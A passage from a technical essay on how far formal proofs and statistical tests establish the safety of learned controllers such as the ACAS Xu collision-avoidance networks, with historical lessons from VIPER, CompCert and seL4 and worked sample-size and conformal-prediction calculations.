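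With the original networks, the search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute. In one encounter, the ownship flies at 114 feet per second, and an intruder at the same altitude approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second. They start 61,462 feet apart. According to a calculation from the published starting values, the intruder would pass about 4,250 feet away if the ownship flew straight on. Instead, the system advises a weak right turn after 7 seconds and keeps the ownship turning until it is back in the intruder's path. After 61 seconds, the aircraft are 254 feet apart.

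This encounter does not contradict the Reluplex proofs, because none of the ten properties applies at any point in it. Properties 1 to 4, for example, require an ownship speed of at least 980 feet per second. Property 6 comes closest to applying. Katz and colleagues summarise it as "If the intruder is sufficiently far away, the network advises COC" (clear of conflict), and they proved it for the same network that starts the turn here, when the intruder is about 54,500 feet away. But the formal property covers only relative headings in a band 0.005 radians (0.3 degrees) wide, in which the aircraft fly in almost exactly opposite directions. In Bak and Tran's encounter, the aircraft's headings differ by 17 degrees. The summary is false for this network, even though the formal property holds.

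Another encounter shows a probable cause of some failures. As the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, its bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network receives very different numbers, and the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision.

Such failures are rare. In random simulations at equal altitude, Bak and Tran found about 17 near-collisions per 1.5 million encounters. They drew the starting conditions uniformly, so this rate does not estimate the risk in real traffic.

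### Closed-loop proofs for parts of the problem

Some parts of the closed-loop problem have proofs. Bak and Tran proved that the system avoids near-collisions for ownship speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only if it rounds its inputs to the grid before running the networks. At 964 feet per second, they found a near-collision with the original networks. Julian and Kochenderfer had earlier proved a simplified horizontal system safe for bounded turn rates, with smaller networks and fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second.

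In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues verified the ACAS Xu networks in all ten of the equal-altitude encounters they analysed, including one in which a faster intruder approaches from behind. Each encounter has fixed speeds, and the ownship's starting position varies by up to 5,000 feet in one direction and 200 feet in the other. The networks act every two seconds instead of every second. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say they did not intend the ten cases to cover all possible encounters. Bak and Tran's results show how much this caveat matters, because a reader could easily take ten successes out of ten as evidence that the whole system is safe.

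Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, judged that existing tools could probably not verify the full range of conditions. They also simulated encounters with all starting conditions random and the aircraft at equal altitude. About 8 in a million ended in a near-collision when the intruder flew straight, compared with about 400 to 600 in a million when it held a constant turn.

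### Short horizons and doomed states

A closed-loop proof can also fail to establish the wanted property if its time horizon is too short. In the encounter with the slow ownship, the aircraft are still 1,299 feet apart after 60 seconds. A proof that they avoid a near-collision for 60 seconds from that starting state would be correct, but the near-collision happens one second later.

The cruise control benchmark has the same weakness. The zero-acceleration controller passes the 5-second test, but by the benchmark's equations it would hit the lead car 10 to 12 seconds after the start if the lead car kept braking.

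A longer horizon helps only if it covers the whole period of danger, and one of Bak and Tran's encounters lasts 159 seconds. The alternative is to prove, as with barrier functions, that the system stays in a safe set for all time. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) takes this approach, which also avoids analysing the network and the equations of motion together.

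The safe set must exclude states from which a crash is unavoidable. Suppose engineers define a car as safe whenever it is more than zero metres from a wall. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, 20 metres from the wall, is in the safe set and will still be there after the next control period of a tenth of a second. But it needs 90 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it will hit the wall at about 26 metres per second. A proof that covers only the next control period would be true but would not rule out this crash. A suitable safe set would contain only states from which the car can stop before reaching the wall.

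### Local robustness

Many verification results for networks concern local robustness rather than a property of the physical system. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines a network as locally robust at an input with a known correct label if it gives that label to every input within a chosen distance. Kaulen and colleagues explain that a single test problem in VNN-COMP may consist of one classifier, one image and one such distance.

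The proof covers only the neighbourhood of the chosen input. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points. At three, they proved that no change of up to 0.1 in any of the inputs alters the advisory. At the other two, a change of 0.05 or less can alter it. If these figures refer to inputs scaled to run from −1 to 1, as Sheikhi and Bak describe, a change of up to 0.1 either way spans a tenth of each input's range. With five inputs, each proof then covers 0.1⁵, or one hundred-thousandth, of the input space.

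The original advisory may also be wrong. Katz and colleagues require only that nearby inputs receive the same advisory as the chosen point, so a network that always advised "clear of conflict" would be robust everywhere. Kwiatkowska and Zhang's definition excludes this by using the correct label, but applying it requires knowing that label.

For ACAS Xu, the networks' own advisories are a poor substitute for the correct ones. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the reference tables. The networks agree with the tables in 92 to 99% of states where the tables advise "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70% of states where the tables advise a turn. If the tables are right, a proof of robustness in Katz and colleagues' sense around a state where a network disagrees with them would establish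 that the network consistently gives the wrong advisory.

### Vacuous proofs

A statement of the form "if P, then Q" is vacuously true whenever P is impossible. Suppose someone copies property 3 but types 3.20 instead of 3.10 as the lower limit for the relative heading in radians. The heading never exceeds π, about 3.14, so no input meets the condition, and every network satisfies the mistyped property.

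Verifiers normally search for an input that meets the premises and breaks the conclusion. If none exists, they return "holds", even if no input meets the premises. Kaulen and colleagues describe this convention for VNN-COMP, and Boniol and colleagues use an equivalent test on the reference tables.

A premise can also be reasonable but impossible in the model. The lead car in the cruise control benchmark never brakes harder than −2, so the statement "if the lead car brakes with a command of −8, the cars do not collide" is true in that model for any controller.

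A property checked on a grid can similarly hold only because no grid point meets its conditions. The ACAS Xu tables contain 39 values for the relative heading, on average about 9 degrees apart, but properties 5 and 6 restrict it to a band 0.3 degrees wide. If none of the 39 values fell inside the band, both properties would hold for any table on this grid. At least one value evidently falls inside it, because Boniol and colleagues found states in the tables that violate property 5.

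### Checking the specification

Vacuity is the easiest of these faults to detect. An engineer can delete the conclusion and ask the verifier for any input that meets the premises. If none exists, the proof is vacuous. The engineer should still inspect any input the verifier finds, because premises that only a bizarre situation can satisfy are nearly as bad as premises that nothing satisfies. For a closed loop, the equivalent check is to find a simulated run in which the premises hold.

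Another test is to apply the specification to deliberately faulty controllers, which it should reject, much as programmers use mutation testing to check whether their tests would catch a bug. A network that always advises "clear of conflict" fails the ten ACAS Xu properties because it violates properties 3, 4, 5 and 9. But a controller that obeys the properties where they apply and otherwise turns towards the intruder satisfies all ten. At equal altitude, once the system has advised a turn, the properties do not restrict the next advisory while the intruder is between 1,800 and about 55,900 feet away, so the faulty controller could cause a collision during most of the encounter.

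Domain experts can recognise a requirement that is logically sound but wrong. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so the fault was in the specification. Even so, *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) treats violations of property 2 as unsafe and calculates that they make up at least 2.35% of the relevant inputs for one network. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) reverses the property, describing it as a ban on "clear of conflict" being the best advisory instead of the worst. This mistake is easy to make when the lowest score is the best. A pilot would probably notice it, since the reversed property requires a turn even when a very slow aircraft is ten miles behind.

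Experts also have to settle conflicts between a property and the system it is meant to describe. Boniol and colleagues found that the reference tables violate properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 for some previous advisories. The results for properties 1 and 2 are hard to compare with the original ones because the new encoding omits the scores those properties refer to. Properties 5 and 7 hold for the previous advisory that Katz and colleagues tested and fail only for others. Either the tables are wrong in those cases or the properties do not generalise. Boniol and colleagues raise this question but do not answer it, and verification cannot determine which is true.

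### Starting from the hazard

A more systematic approach starts from the accident the system must prevent and derives what the network has to do. Julian, Sharma and colleagues take this approach in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019). They call an advisory "safeable" in a state if later advisories can still keep the aircraft safe, and they calculate the region where each advisory is safeable. If an encounter starts in such a region and the network always chooses a safeable advisory when there is one, the aircraft avoid a collision. This turns a statement about whole encounters into one about single outputs, which Reluplex can check.

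Reluplex found thousands of counterexamples. Some arise because the requirement is too strict. In places, it would have the network switch from one advisory to another at an exact point, which no trained network can be expected to do everywhere. For future work, Julian and colleagues propose looking for regions where at least two advisories are safeable, so that the network can switch anywhere within them. Prebet and colleagues' highway theorem has the same structure, since its safety test for each acceleration follows from the requirement that the cars never collide.

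Engineers can also use the reference table as the specification. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) does this for two simplified collision avoidance systems. It compares the network with the table at every grid point. A small additional table stores the points where the network is wrong, and the system checks that table first. The combined system then matches the reference at every grid point, but the comparison does not cover states between grid points.

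Agreement with the reference table is a much more complete specification than ten selected properties, but the system inherits any fault in the table. The designers of such tables penalise both near-collisions and unnecessary alerts, as Julian and Kochenderfer explain, so the best-scoring advisory is a compromise between the two. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* notes that earlier work had shown the original proposal for ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, to be unsafe. Perfect agreement with a table therefore doesn't establish that the closed-loop system is safe.

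### When a partial specification is useful

The obvious defence of the ten properties is that they can expose real faults, as property 8 did. Katz and colleagues found an input for which the network's advisory differed from the table's. This confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and they planned to retrain the network. Boniol and colleagues later found that the tables satisfy property 8, which supports the diagnosis that the fault was in the network.

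The defence holds when every acceptable controller would satisfy the property. A violation then shows that something is wrong, even if the property covers little of the system's behaviour. Property 2 fails this condition, so we can learn little about safety from its 35 violations. A proof that a property holds is weaker evidence in either case. Proving Property 3 rules out a network that ignores an oncoming aircraft at very close range, which would be a gross failure of training, but it does not show that the network turns early enough to help.

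Passing verification is also less informative if developers retrain a network on the counterexamples until it passes. The network may then improve only in the small regions that the properties cover. Developers can guard against this by reserving some properties for the final check.

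## How have earlier proofs of correctness held up?

Few verified learned controllers have been used in practice, so there is little direct evidence of how often their proofs fail to hold there. Proofs about ordinary chips and programs have a longer record, going back to the 1980s.

### What was proved about VIPER

VIPER is a 32-bit microprocessor for uses where a failure could kill people, such as aviation and nuclear plant control. Three researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a laboratory of the British Ministry of Defence, designed it in the 1980s. They kept it simple so people could reason about it. It has few instructions and no ordinary interrupts, and it halts when it detects an error.

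The designers described VIPER at four levels. The top-level specification defines what each instruction does to the memory and registers. The major-state model divides each instruction into phases, such as fetching it and reading memory. The block model describes the main components and their connections. Manufacturers can make a chip from the gate-level design. The plan was to prove that each lower level correctly implements the one above it.

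NASA commissioned a review of the result, *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991), which found only one complete formal proof in the chain.

| Levels compared | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| top level and major-state model | machine-checked proof | complete |
| top level and block model | machine-checked analysis | unfinished |
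| block model and gate-level design | simulation with over 6,000 input patterns | no proof that the patterns cover every case |

Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge carried out the first two VIPER proofs. The complete proof took six months and more than a million inference steps, but it does not show that VIPER can add. Cohn explains in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that the same formula stands for the arithmetic unit at both levels, so the proof never has to evaluate it.

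The block model does include arithmetic. Cohn derived what each instruction does in that model but did not prove that the results match the top-level specification. Some of the missing steps look easy. To add two 32-bit words, the top level extends each word by copying its first bit, adds them, and keeps the last 32 bits of the 34-bit sum. The block model skips the extension and keeps the last 32 bits of a 33-bit sum. An example with 4-bit words shows why the two should agree. For 1111 + 0001, the first method gives 100000 and the second gives 10000, and both end in 0000. According to Brock and Hunt, other cases were much less clear, and nobody had developed the library of theorems about bit strings that the proof needed.

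RSRE checked the gate-level design with a method called intelligent exhaustion. If one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so a single simulation with the other input marked "unknown" covers two cases. With enough such patterns, simulation can amount to a proof. But RSRE never showed that its patterns covered every case. The method also could not handle the whole arithmetic unit at once, so the researchers checked it in eight 4-bit slices. They also translated the block model by hand between two languages that had no formal connection.

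Even a finished chain would have left out some of VIPER's safety features. The top-level specification does not describe what happens when an operator resets the processor or when memory fails to respond in time. Cohn therefore had to assume that neither happens while an instruction is running. She points out that a fully verified block model could still reset incorrectly.

The work found errors in the models. In the major-state model, for example, the test for illegal instructions examined the previous instruction instead of the one just fetched. The chips did not have this fault, because the manufacturers had not built them from that model. Cohn did not find this reassuring, because if errors in the verified description do not show up in the product, a proof about that description may not establish much about the product either. She also swapped the names of two lines when she translated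 the designers' block diagram into logic. She still derived plausible results, and only a chance inspection revealed the mistake.

### The advertised claim and the lawsuit

Promotional material that Cohn quotes said that VIPER had "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". Another advertisement claimed a proof for the gate-level design. Cohn objected that nobody can prove anything about a physical chip, and she knew of no formal proof at or near the gate level. She asked that anyone who calls a system "verified" also state the levels of the models, the features left out and the assumptions about normal operation. She guessed that the correctness of abstract designs contributed relatively little to the reliability of real systems at the time, though she stressed that this was not an expert opinion.

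Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified", although engineers had simulated it extensively and checked it informally. In the foreword to their report, the project's leader, John Kershaw, accepted that the proof was incomplete. He added that RSRE had repeated the low-level checks in 1989 with a better method. That method confirmed all of the latest design except some circuits that were too large for it to check.

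Charter Technologies, a small English firm, had bought licences to sell software and development tools for VIPER. In January 1991 it sued the ministry for negligent misrepresentation, alleging that nobody had proved the design and that it had wasted its money and work. The ministry denied this. According to a newspaper article reprinted by RISKS Digest (1991), an online forum on computer risks, the ministry had required Charter to deposit £75,000 against legal costs. Charter stopped trading in May and dropped the case, so no court ruled on what counts as a proof.

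The dispute was probably not the only cause of VIPER's commercial failure. MacKenzie reports in *Knowing Machines* that buyers preferred processors they knew, even those with known bugs, and that VIPER was too slow and simple for many uses. In 1988 a defence minister told Parliament that he expected VIPER to be in critical equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988). In 1991 another minister said that no safety-critical system under the ministry's control used it, and that nobody had found an error in the design (Hansard, 1991).

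VIPER's proof was overstated, though the chip itself may have been excellent. The chip had no known design faults even though most of the advertised proof did not exist, so a clean record is weak evidence for the value of a proof.

### Can anyone prove a program correct?

In 1988, while Cohn was working on VIPER, the philosopher James Fetzer argued that program verification could not be a completely reliable method, even in theory. He reasoned that people can prove theorems about algorithms because algorithms are abstract, but a running program is a physical process. People can learn about physical processes only from experience, which never gives certainty, so no proof can guarantee how a running program will behave.

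Ten computer scientists replied in an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart et al., 1989), that Fetzer was attacking a straw man because verification researchers did not claim absolute guarantees about hardware. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had claimed such guarantees. Hoare had written that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be deduced from its text. The mathematician Richard Dudley later noticed that a widely used version of this quotation left out the words "in any given environment", which considerably weaken the claim.

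The logician Jon Barwise gave the most useful reply in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), which treats verification as applied mathematics. Engineers prove theorems about a model of a computer, just as astronomers prove theorems about a model of the solar system, and the results apply to the real system to the extent that the model fits it. Usually nobody can prove the fit, but experience can give good reasons to trust it. Barwise thinks that people who work on program verification sometimes confuse a model with the thing it represents, which he calls the "Fallacy of Identification."

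This leaves less disagreement than the tone of the exchange suggests. Fetzer later insisted that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics, and Kershaw concedes in the foreword that nobody can strictly prove anything about a physical device. In Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin's formula, Fetzer's point is that proving the model-level guarantee cannot also establish the assumption A. He is right, and the point applies to every learned controller, but it does not follow that verification achieves little. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, argues that Fetzer's objection works only against someone who would give up testing altogether.

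How often the assumptions fail is an empirical question. In a set of notes, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1989) listed several ways a verified program could still go wrong. The machine may break, its manual may describe it incorrectly, and the compiler or the proof checker may contain a bug. Later researchers looked for such faults in verified software.

### Where testers found the faults

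A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. CompCert is a C compiler, and most of it comes with a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves as the original does. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr tested CompCert and several ordinary compilers using their tool Csmith, which generates random C programs that have only one correct result. They compiled each program with different compilers and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs.

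Six bugs found in CompCert silently produced wrong code, all in the front end, which the proof did not cover at the time. In one case, the front end treated both numbers as unsigned when comparing −1 with a value that was either 0 or 1. This turned a 32-bit −1 into 4,294,967,295 and reversed the answer.

Two other faults involved the specification. On PowerPC processors, the instruction that reserves memory for a function stores the amount in only 16 bits. CompCert's formal description of the processor omitted this limit, so the proof allowed instructions that do not exist. The omission is an example of McCarthy's incorrect manual. It did little harm because the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the instructions.

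The researchers then tested a newer version of CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no wrong code. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in its middle stages, where it rearranges a program to make it faster, but they found none in CompCert's. This is strong evidence that the proof worked, although CompCert also has fewer opportunities to make mistakes because it rearranges programs less aggressively than the leading compilers.

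Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy read and tested the code of three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, for *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). Such systems keep data consistent across computers that exchange messages. The researchers found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or return wrong results to users.

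Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the unproved code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. In one case, the proof assumed that each message would arrive only once, but the network could deliver duplicates. Three bugs were in specifications and two were in the verification tools, which could accept an incorrect program if the prover crashed. None were in the proved protocols. The researchers also built a testing toolkit for the interfaces, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

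Neither study gives a failure rate. Both were deliberate searches for bugs, which can miss some. The systems they examined also came from unusually skilled teams, who might have written good code without a proof. Still, the pattern is consistent, and Paulson writes that the evidence suggests people do not find bugs in verified code. The PowerPC faults qualify this slightly, because an error in CompCert's specification meant that its proved part could emit an invalid instruction.

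### How seL4's developers state their assumptions

seL4 is an operating system kernel, the program that controls access to the processor and memory and keeps other programs apart. The original proof, published in 2009, showed that about 8,700 lines of C code follow a formal specification. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct.

The developers publish what the proof implies and what it assumes. For example, it implies that the kernel code never overruns a buffer or follows an invalid pointer. The assumptions include correct start-up code, correct handling of the processor's caches, and no device that bypasses the kernel to write to memory. They also warn that the proofs do not rule out information leaks through timing. Separate documentation lists which versions of the kernel have which proofs, since a proof for one type of processor does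 not cover another.

A reader can check each of these assumptions against a planned product. The developers have also used the list as a research agenda. For some processors, they later proved that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so they no longer had to assume that the compiler was correct. The list does not include estimates of how likely each remaining assumption is to fail.

The developers also continue to test. One of them, Gerwin Klein, told Paulson that they test the code that the proof assumes is correct and the versions that have no proof. They even test verified code, to measure how fast it runs and to see whether it does what users expect, which checks the specification.

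Some hardware announcements have also become more careful than VIPER's. Design & Reuse's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* describes a proof that covers executions of any length on a processor core, and warns in the same passage against relying on any single verification technique.

### Why learned controllers may do worse

In these projects, proofs seem to have removed most of the faults from the parts they covered, and the remaining faults were mainly in specifications, tools and unproved interfaces. A verified learned controller should benefit in the same way if its verifier is sound, although its interfaces are harder to describe. The false "holds" answers in SoundnessBench show that verifiers are not always sound.

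A compiler or a kernel interacts mostly with things that people designed. A manual defines the PowerPC instruction, so once someone noticed the missing limit, the developers could look up the right value and correct their model for good. But engineers have to estimate from measurements what a lidar or a camera will register in a given place, because no manual defines it, and the answer can change when a sensor gets dirty.

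A proof about a learned controller is harder to extend than one about a compiler, because it relies on a model of the plant. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proof to the conversions between number types that had caused them. A disturbance bound can weaken the assumptions in a plant model but cannot remove them. Barwise anticipated this problem. He thought that many faults in working systems come from situations the designers did not foresee, and that a computer is far easier to model than its users and surroundings.

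Testing the interface is also slower. Csmith could run an enormous number of programs because each test needed only a computer. The racing car study needed people, a car and a hallway, and completed 120 runs in each of two conditions. When the reflective surfaces were exposed, two of the verified networks crashed the car in most runs, a far worse result than any recorded for CompCert or seL4.

A tiny discrepancy can make software fail completely. Paulson compares it to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. But a physical system with feedback often tolerates small errors, because the controller measures the result of each action and corrects it. If the car's brakes are 2% weaker than modelled, the cruise controller will probably still keep its distance. Feedback does not help when the sensor is wrong, because the controller then corrects towards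 the wrong state.

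## What can an argument with gaps establish?

Some learned controllers are too large for any verifier, and some operate in environments too complicated to describe with equations. Engineers then use test runs, simulations and estimates to argue that the controller is safe. Such an argument has a gap wherever a step from its assumptions to its conclusion is unjustified.

### Four kinds of gap

| Gap | Example | How the conclusion could be false |
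|---|---|---|
| Someone samples cases instead of covering them all | 1,000 simulated highway runs without a crash | an untested case fails |
| Nobody has shown that an approximation errs on the safe side | a solver interpolates safety values between grid points | the true value is worse than the interpolated one |
| Someone leaves a step unproved | the unfinished proof about VIPER's block model | the missing step is wrong |
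| Someone estimates a quantity | limits on a camera system's error, taken from test images | the true error exceeds the estimate |

An argument can use approximation without having a gap. Reachability tools approximate at every step, but they always enlarge the set of reachable states, so the approximation cannot cause them to miss a failure.

Engineers can also turn a gap into an assumption. If they assume that the interpolation error never exceeds 0.01 and prove everything else, the proof has no gaps. The assumption may still be false, but readers can see it and test it.

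A proof that covers only part of the state space may have no gaps in its reasoning about that part. Akinwande and colleagues report that their method "resolves over 80% of the state space" in the colour version of the emergency braking problem. That figure includes cells where they found a violation, and they proved fewer than half of all cells safe. The undecided cells do not weaken the proof for the cells shown to be safe.

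### How many failure-free runs are enough?

Sampling cannot show that a controller never fails, but it can support a weaker conclusion about how often it fails, and that conclusion can have a complete proof. Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that N runs all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is greater than some limit a, this probability is less than (1 − a)ᴺ. To make such a lucky streak rarer than d, engineers choose N so that

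(1 − a)ᴺ ≤ d

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − a), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

N ≥ ln(d) / ln(1 − a)

For a = 0.001 and d = 0.000001, the right-hand side is 13,808.6, so 13,809 failure-free runs are enough. Engineers can then state with 99.9999% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%.

The 99.9999% confidence level describes the test procedure. If the true failure rate were above 0.1%, fewer than one in a million test campaigns of this size would finish without a failure. This confidence level is not the probability that the controller is safe, which also depends on what engineers knew about it beforehand.

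Lowering the limit on the failure rate adds far more runs than raising the confidence. With the limit still at 0.1%, 95% confidence takes 2,995 runs, and 99.9999% confidence takes less than five times as many. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million at the higher confidence takes about 13.8 million runs. Small tests can exclude only high failure rates. A perfect score in one condition of the racing car study was ten safe runs in ten, which at 95% confidence excludes only failure rates above 26%.

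The formula does not include the size of the network or the equations of the plant, so engineers can apply it to a real car, or to a detailed simulator with cameras, weather and traffic that no verifier can handle. At 7 seconds each, 13,809 runs of the racing car would take about 27 hours of driving, plus the time to return the car to the start. Simulated runs are easier, but they bound the failure rate only in the simulator.

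A few failures do not ruin the test. If k of the N runs fail, the condition becomes

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) aⁱ(1 − a)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ d

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left side is the probability of seeing at most k failures when the true rate is exactly a. With one failure, the same claim takes about 16,700 runs instead of 13,809. Engineers have to fix N in advance, because a team that adds runs after every failure until the condition holds gives itself extra chances to pass. If they change the controller after a failure, they must start counting again.

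In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) applied this condition to three simulated vehicles that steer to avoid one another. The state has nine dimensions, too many for the usual grid computation, so they trained a neural network to estimate how safe each state is. They then drew random starting states from the region where the estimate exceeds a threshold, simulated the learned controller from each, and counted the collisions.

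An earlier method accepted only regions in which no sampled run had failed. It gave a region with a volume of 0.56, of which at least 99.999% was safe. By allowing some failures, Lin and Bansal could use a region 45% larger, with a volume of 0.81, of which at least 99.974% was safe. They set d at 10⁻¹⁶. At that value, the formula requires about 3.7 million failure-free runs for the 99.999% figure.

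Such a small d also allows some choice among regions. If a team fixes 1,000 thresholds in advance and reports the best result, the chance that any of the 1,000 bounds is wrong is still at most 10⁻¹³.

Whether the larger region is the better choice depends on where its unsafe states lie, which the theorem does not specify. If they lie near the edge of the region and the vehicles often start there, the collision rate could be much higher than 0.026%.

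### Conformal prediction and scenario optimisation

Conformal prediction uses recorded runs to set a limit that a future run will probably stay within. Suppose engineers want to know how far a real car may stray from its model. They record 99 runs and sort them by their largest deviation. If the 95th smallest is 0.4 metres, and the next run comes from the same conditions as the others, it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 0.4 metres. This is because the new run is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking of 100 runs, and only five of those places are above the limit.

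For N recorded runs and an allowed failure probability a, the limit is the ⌈(1 − a)(N + 1)⌉th smallest value, where the brackets mean rounding up. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) sets out this result and its conditions. If ⌈(1 − a)(N + 1)⌉ is greater than N, there is no finite limit, so a failure probability of 0.1% requires at least 999 runs.

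Engineers can use the limit in a proof. If a robust reachability analysis shows that the car is safe for every deviation up to 0.4 metres, the next run is safe with a probability of at least 95%. The estimate no longer leaves a gap in the argument, but the conclusion is now probabilistic.

Conformal prediction needs only 999 runs for a rate of 0.1%, compared with 13,809 under the earlier formula, because it controls only the average rate over all the sets of runs that the engineers might have recorded. For the set they actually have, the probability that future runs exceed the limit more than 0.1% of the time is 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 37%. Reducing that risk to one in a million takes 13,809 runs, as before. O'Sullivan and colleagues call this stronger kind of guarantee "calibration conditional". If a report gives only "99.9%", readers can't tell which kind of guarantee applies.

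Scenario optimisation chooses a design as well as testing it. Engineers collect N random scenarios, such as different loads and road surfaces, and look for the settings that perform best while meeting the safety constraint in every scenario. They may discard a few scenarios as outliers. If the design has s adjustable settings and the engineers discard r scenarios, then under certain conditions the average probability that a new scenario breaks the constraint is at most

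(r + s) / (N + 1)

With five settings, 999 scenarios and none discarded, the limit is 0.5%. Discarding five scenarios raises it to 1%. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026), a follow-up, also treats discarded scenarios as permitted exceptions, and extends this treatment to the broader sample-and-discard procedures that control engineers routinely use.

The bound is much better suited to a controller with a few gains to tune than to a neural network. The cruise control network has about 1,800 weights and biases, so a limit of 1% would take roughly 180,000 scenarios. Even then the theorem would not apply, because it requires the constraint to be convex in the settings. Convexity roughly means that a blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable, but averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one. The practical alternative is to finish training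 and then test the fixed network on fresh scenarios, as in the sample-size calculation.

Conformal prediction and scenario optimisation are closely related. Lin and Bansal prove that a common form of conformal prediction is a special case of scenario optimisation, and O'Sullivan and colleagues derive results about each method from the other. Engineers can therefore choose whichever suits the task, but switching methods will not avoid a doubtful assumption, since both rely on the same ones.

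### When future conditions differ from the sample

All these guarantees assume that future conditions come from the distribution that the engineers sampled. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin call this the "no distribution shift" assumption and note that if it fails, engineers can no longer trust the guarantees from conformal prediction. More data from the old conditions does not help, so even 13,809 runs on dry roads give engineers no bound on the failure rate on ice.

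A shift in operating conditions can greatly change the failure rate. In Sheikhi and Bak's random ACAS Xu encounters, near-collisions were at least 50 times as common when the intruder held a constant turn as when it flew straight. The two verified DDPG racing controllers were safe in most runs with the reflective surfaces covered, but crashed in most runs with them exposed. A statistical guarantee based on the runs with covered surfaces would have been as misleading about the runs with exposed surfaces as the proof was.

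The runs also have to be independent, or at least exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Suppose a team cuts one afternoon's drive into 14,000 one-second clips. The clips share the same light, tyres and road, so they are closer to one sample than to 14,000 as evidence about other days. Runs on a draining battery are not exchangeable either, because the later ones differ systematically from the earlier ones.

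Runtime monitors can check for signs that operating conditions have shifted, but some conditions are not random draws. An opponent who studies the controller will choose a situation in which it fails, however rare that situation was in testing.

### Searching for failures

Engineers can also search for cases where a controller violates the property, instead of measuring how often it does. The simplest search tests random cases. A gradient search starts from one case, calculates which small change would bring the system closest to a violation, makes that change and repeats.

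One counterexample proves that the property is false of the model, no matter how the search found it. Akinwande and colleagues search for counterexamples before any other analysis because the search takes the least computation. Uniform random sampling found most of the failing trajectories in their experiments. They recompute each failure with more precise arithmetic before counting it, to guard against false alarms from rounding.

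A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Prebet and colleagues' second highway network completed 1,000 runs without a crash. By the sample-size formula, this rules out only crash rates above about 0.3% at 95% confidence, and only in the traffic used for those runs. A search guided by a verifier still produced thousands of crashes. The formula does not apply to a gradient search, because the search does not draw its cases independently from operating conditions.

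When a search finds no failures, the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search is at finding failures that exist. Researchers can measure this by planting known failures, as SoundnessBench does, or by comparing one search with others on ordinary problems. In the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, the small tool SuperSimple, which uses a standard gradient search and runs on an ordinary processor, found 1,007 violations in the regular track. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, found 1,182, so SuperSimple missed at least 175, and the number that every tool missed is unknown.

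### Sampled verdicts in a competition

SobolBox uses a failure search as a verifier. It treats the network as a black box, evaluates it at evenly spread inputs and then uses optimisation to search for the highest and lowest outputs it can find. If the range it has found contains no violation, it returns "holds".

Unlike interval arithmetic, whose computed range always contains the true range, SobolBox computes a range that lies inside the true one, so it can miss violations. For example, evaluating the toy network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) only at x = −0.5, 0 and 0.5 gives outputs from 0 to 0.5. The property "y is at most 0.9" then appears to hold, but it fails at x = 1. Optimisation would easily find this failure, but it is not guaranteed to find one in a complicated network. The tool's developer calls its "holds" answers "high-confidence but unsound".

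NNV normally proves properties by reachability analysis, but it also has a conformal method for larger networks. Its developers say this method gives only probabilistic guarantees.

The competition rules have no separate category for such answers. A "holds" from either tool gets the same score as a proof unless another tool supplies a valid counterexample. The table gives both tools' results in the 2025 regular track under the two counterexample checks that Kaulen and colleagues used, one strict and one with a small tolerance.

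| Tool and check | "Holds" accepted as correct | Incorrect answers | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox, strict | 1,122 | 55 | 593.3 |
| SobolBox, with tolerance | 740 | 437 | 529.0 |
| NNV, strict | 747 | 0 | 796.4 |
| NNV, with tolerance | 728 | 19 | 697.3 |

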